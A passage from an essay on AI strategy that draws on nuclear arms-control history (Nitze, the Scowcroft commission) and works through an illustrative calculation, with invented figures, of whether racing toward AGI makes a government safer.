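An agreement would not have to make the two sides equal in everything. Nitze imagined replacing all long-range land-based missiles with thousands of much smaller ones, each able to carry no more than 200 pounds. No missile that small could destroy more than one silo, and some would always fail. An attacker would therefore use up more missiles than it destroyed, and neither side could gain by striking first. In 1983 the Scowcroft commission similarly proposed spreading warheads over more launchers, so that each launcher would be a less valuable target. It thought this mattered more than quickly reducing the number of warheads.

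For AI, a comparable agreement would leave countries free to compete in medicine and manufacturing but restrict whatever could make a lead decisive. It might limit how quickly AI systems improve their successors, or how many missile interceptors a country puts in space. Nitze warned that some of the most important qualities of a weapon, such as a missile's accuracy, are impossible to verify. Interceptors in orbit would be fairly easy to count, but AI research inside a data centre is more like accuracy, because it matters a great deal and outsiders can hardly see it.

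Verification alone would also not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes it from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. If cheating could bring a DSA, the penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations. The paper finds few concrete proposals for such penalties and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point. A state close to supremacy might accept the sanctions, so they would have to begin early.

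### A break-even sum

A simple calculation shows how a security-only government could weigh these considerations. All the figures are invented.

Suppose the government thinks there is a 30% chance that a leap is possible, meaning that AI could give one state a lead large enough to disarm and dominate its rival. Suppose also that, if a leap is possible, racing reduces the government's chance of being dominated from 35% to 15%. Racing then reduces the overall chance of being dominated by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. It makes the country safer only if it adds less than 6 points to the risk of equally bad outcomes from loss of control, a coup or nuclear war.

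If the chance of a leap is only 5%, racing gains 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 point. Very little added risk is then enough to make racing a mistake.

The sum treats all these disasters as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. If racing added only a risk of human extinction, and extinction were twice as bad as domination by a rival, the break-even points would fall to 3 points and half a point.

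The gain also depends on how the rival responds. Suppose the 35% comes from a 50% chance that the rival races and a 70% chance that it then dominates a state that held back. If the state races instead, that 70% falls to 30%. The table shows what happens if the state's decision to race also changes how likely the rival is to race.

| The rival's behaviour | Risk of domination if the state holds back | Risk if it races | Gain at a 30% chance of a leap | Gain at 5% |
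|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% likely to race either way | 35% | 15% | 6 points | 1 point |
| 50% likely to race, rising to 90% if the state races | 35% | 27% | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Certain to race | 70% | 30% | 12 points | 2 points |

The gain from racing falls by more than half if racing provokes the rival, but doubles if the rival is certain to race anyway. That doubling is why the reply to Parfit's argument is strong. The government's estimate of what its rival will do therefore matters about as much as its estimate of the technology.

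A higher chance of a leap increases the gain from racing, but the government should also raise its estimate of the added risk. AI capable of a decisive leap would be harder to control and more useful for a coup, and a rival that saw the same evidence would have more reason to attack. If no leap is possible, the same project produces only somewhat better AI, and most of these dangers are smaller.

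Suppose racing adds 1 point of risk in any case and another 10 if a leap is possible. With the original 20-point cut in the chance of domination, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a leap | Gain from racing | Added risk | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points | Hold back |
| 10% | 2 points | 1 + 1 = 2 points | Neither |
| 30% | 6 points | 1 + 3 = 4 points | Race |

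If a possible leap adds 20 points of risk instead of 10, racing is never the safer choice. At a 30% chance that a leap is possible, racing gives the government 6 points of safety but adds 7 points of risk. Even if a leap is certainly possible, racing gives it 20 points of safety and adds 21 of risk.
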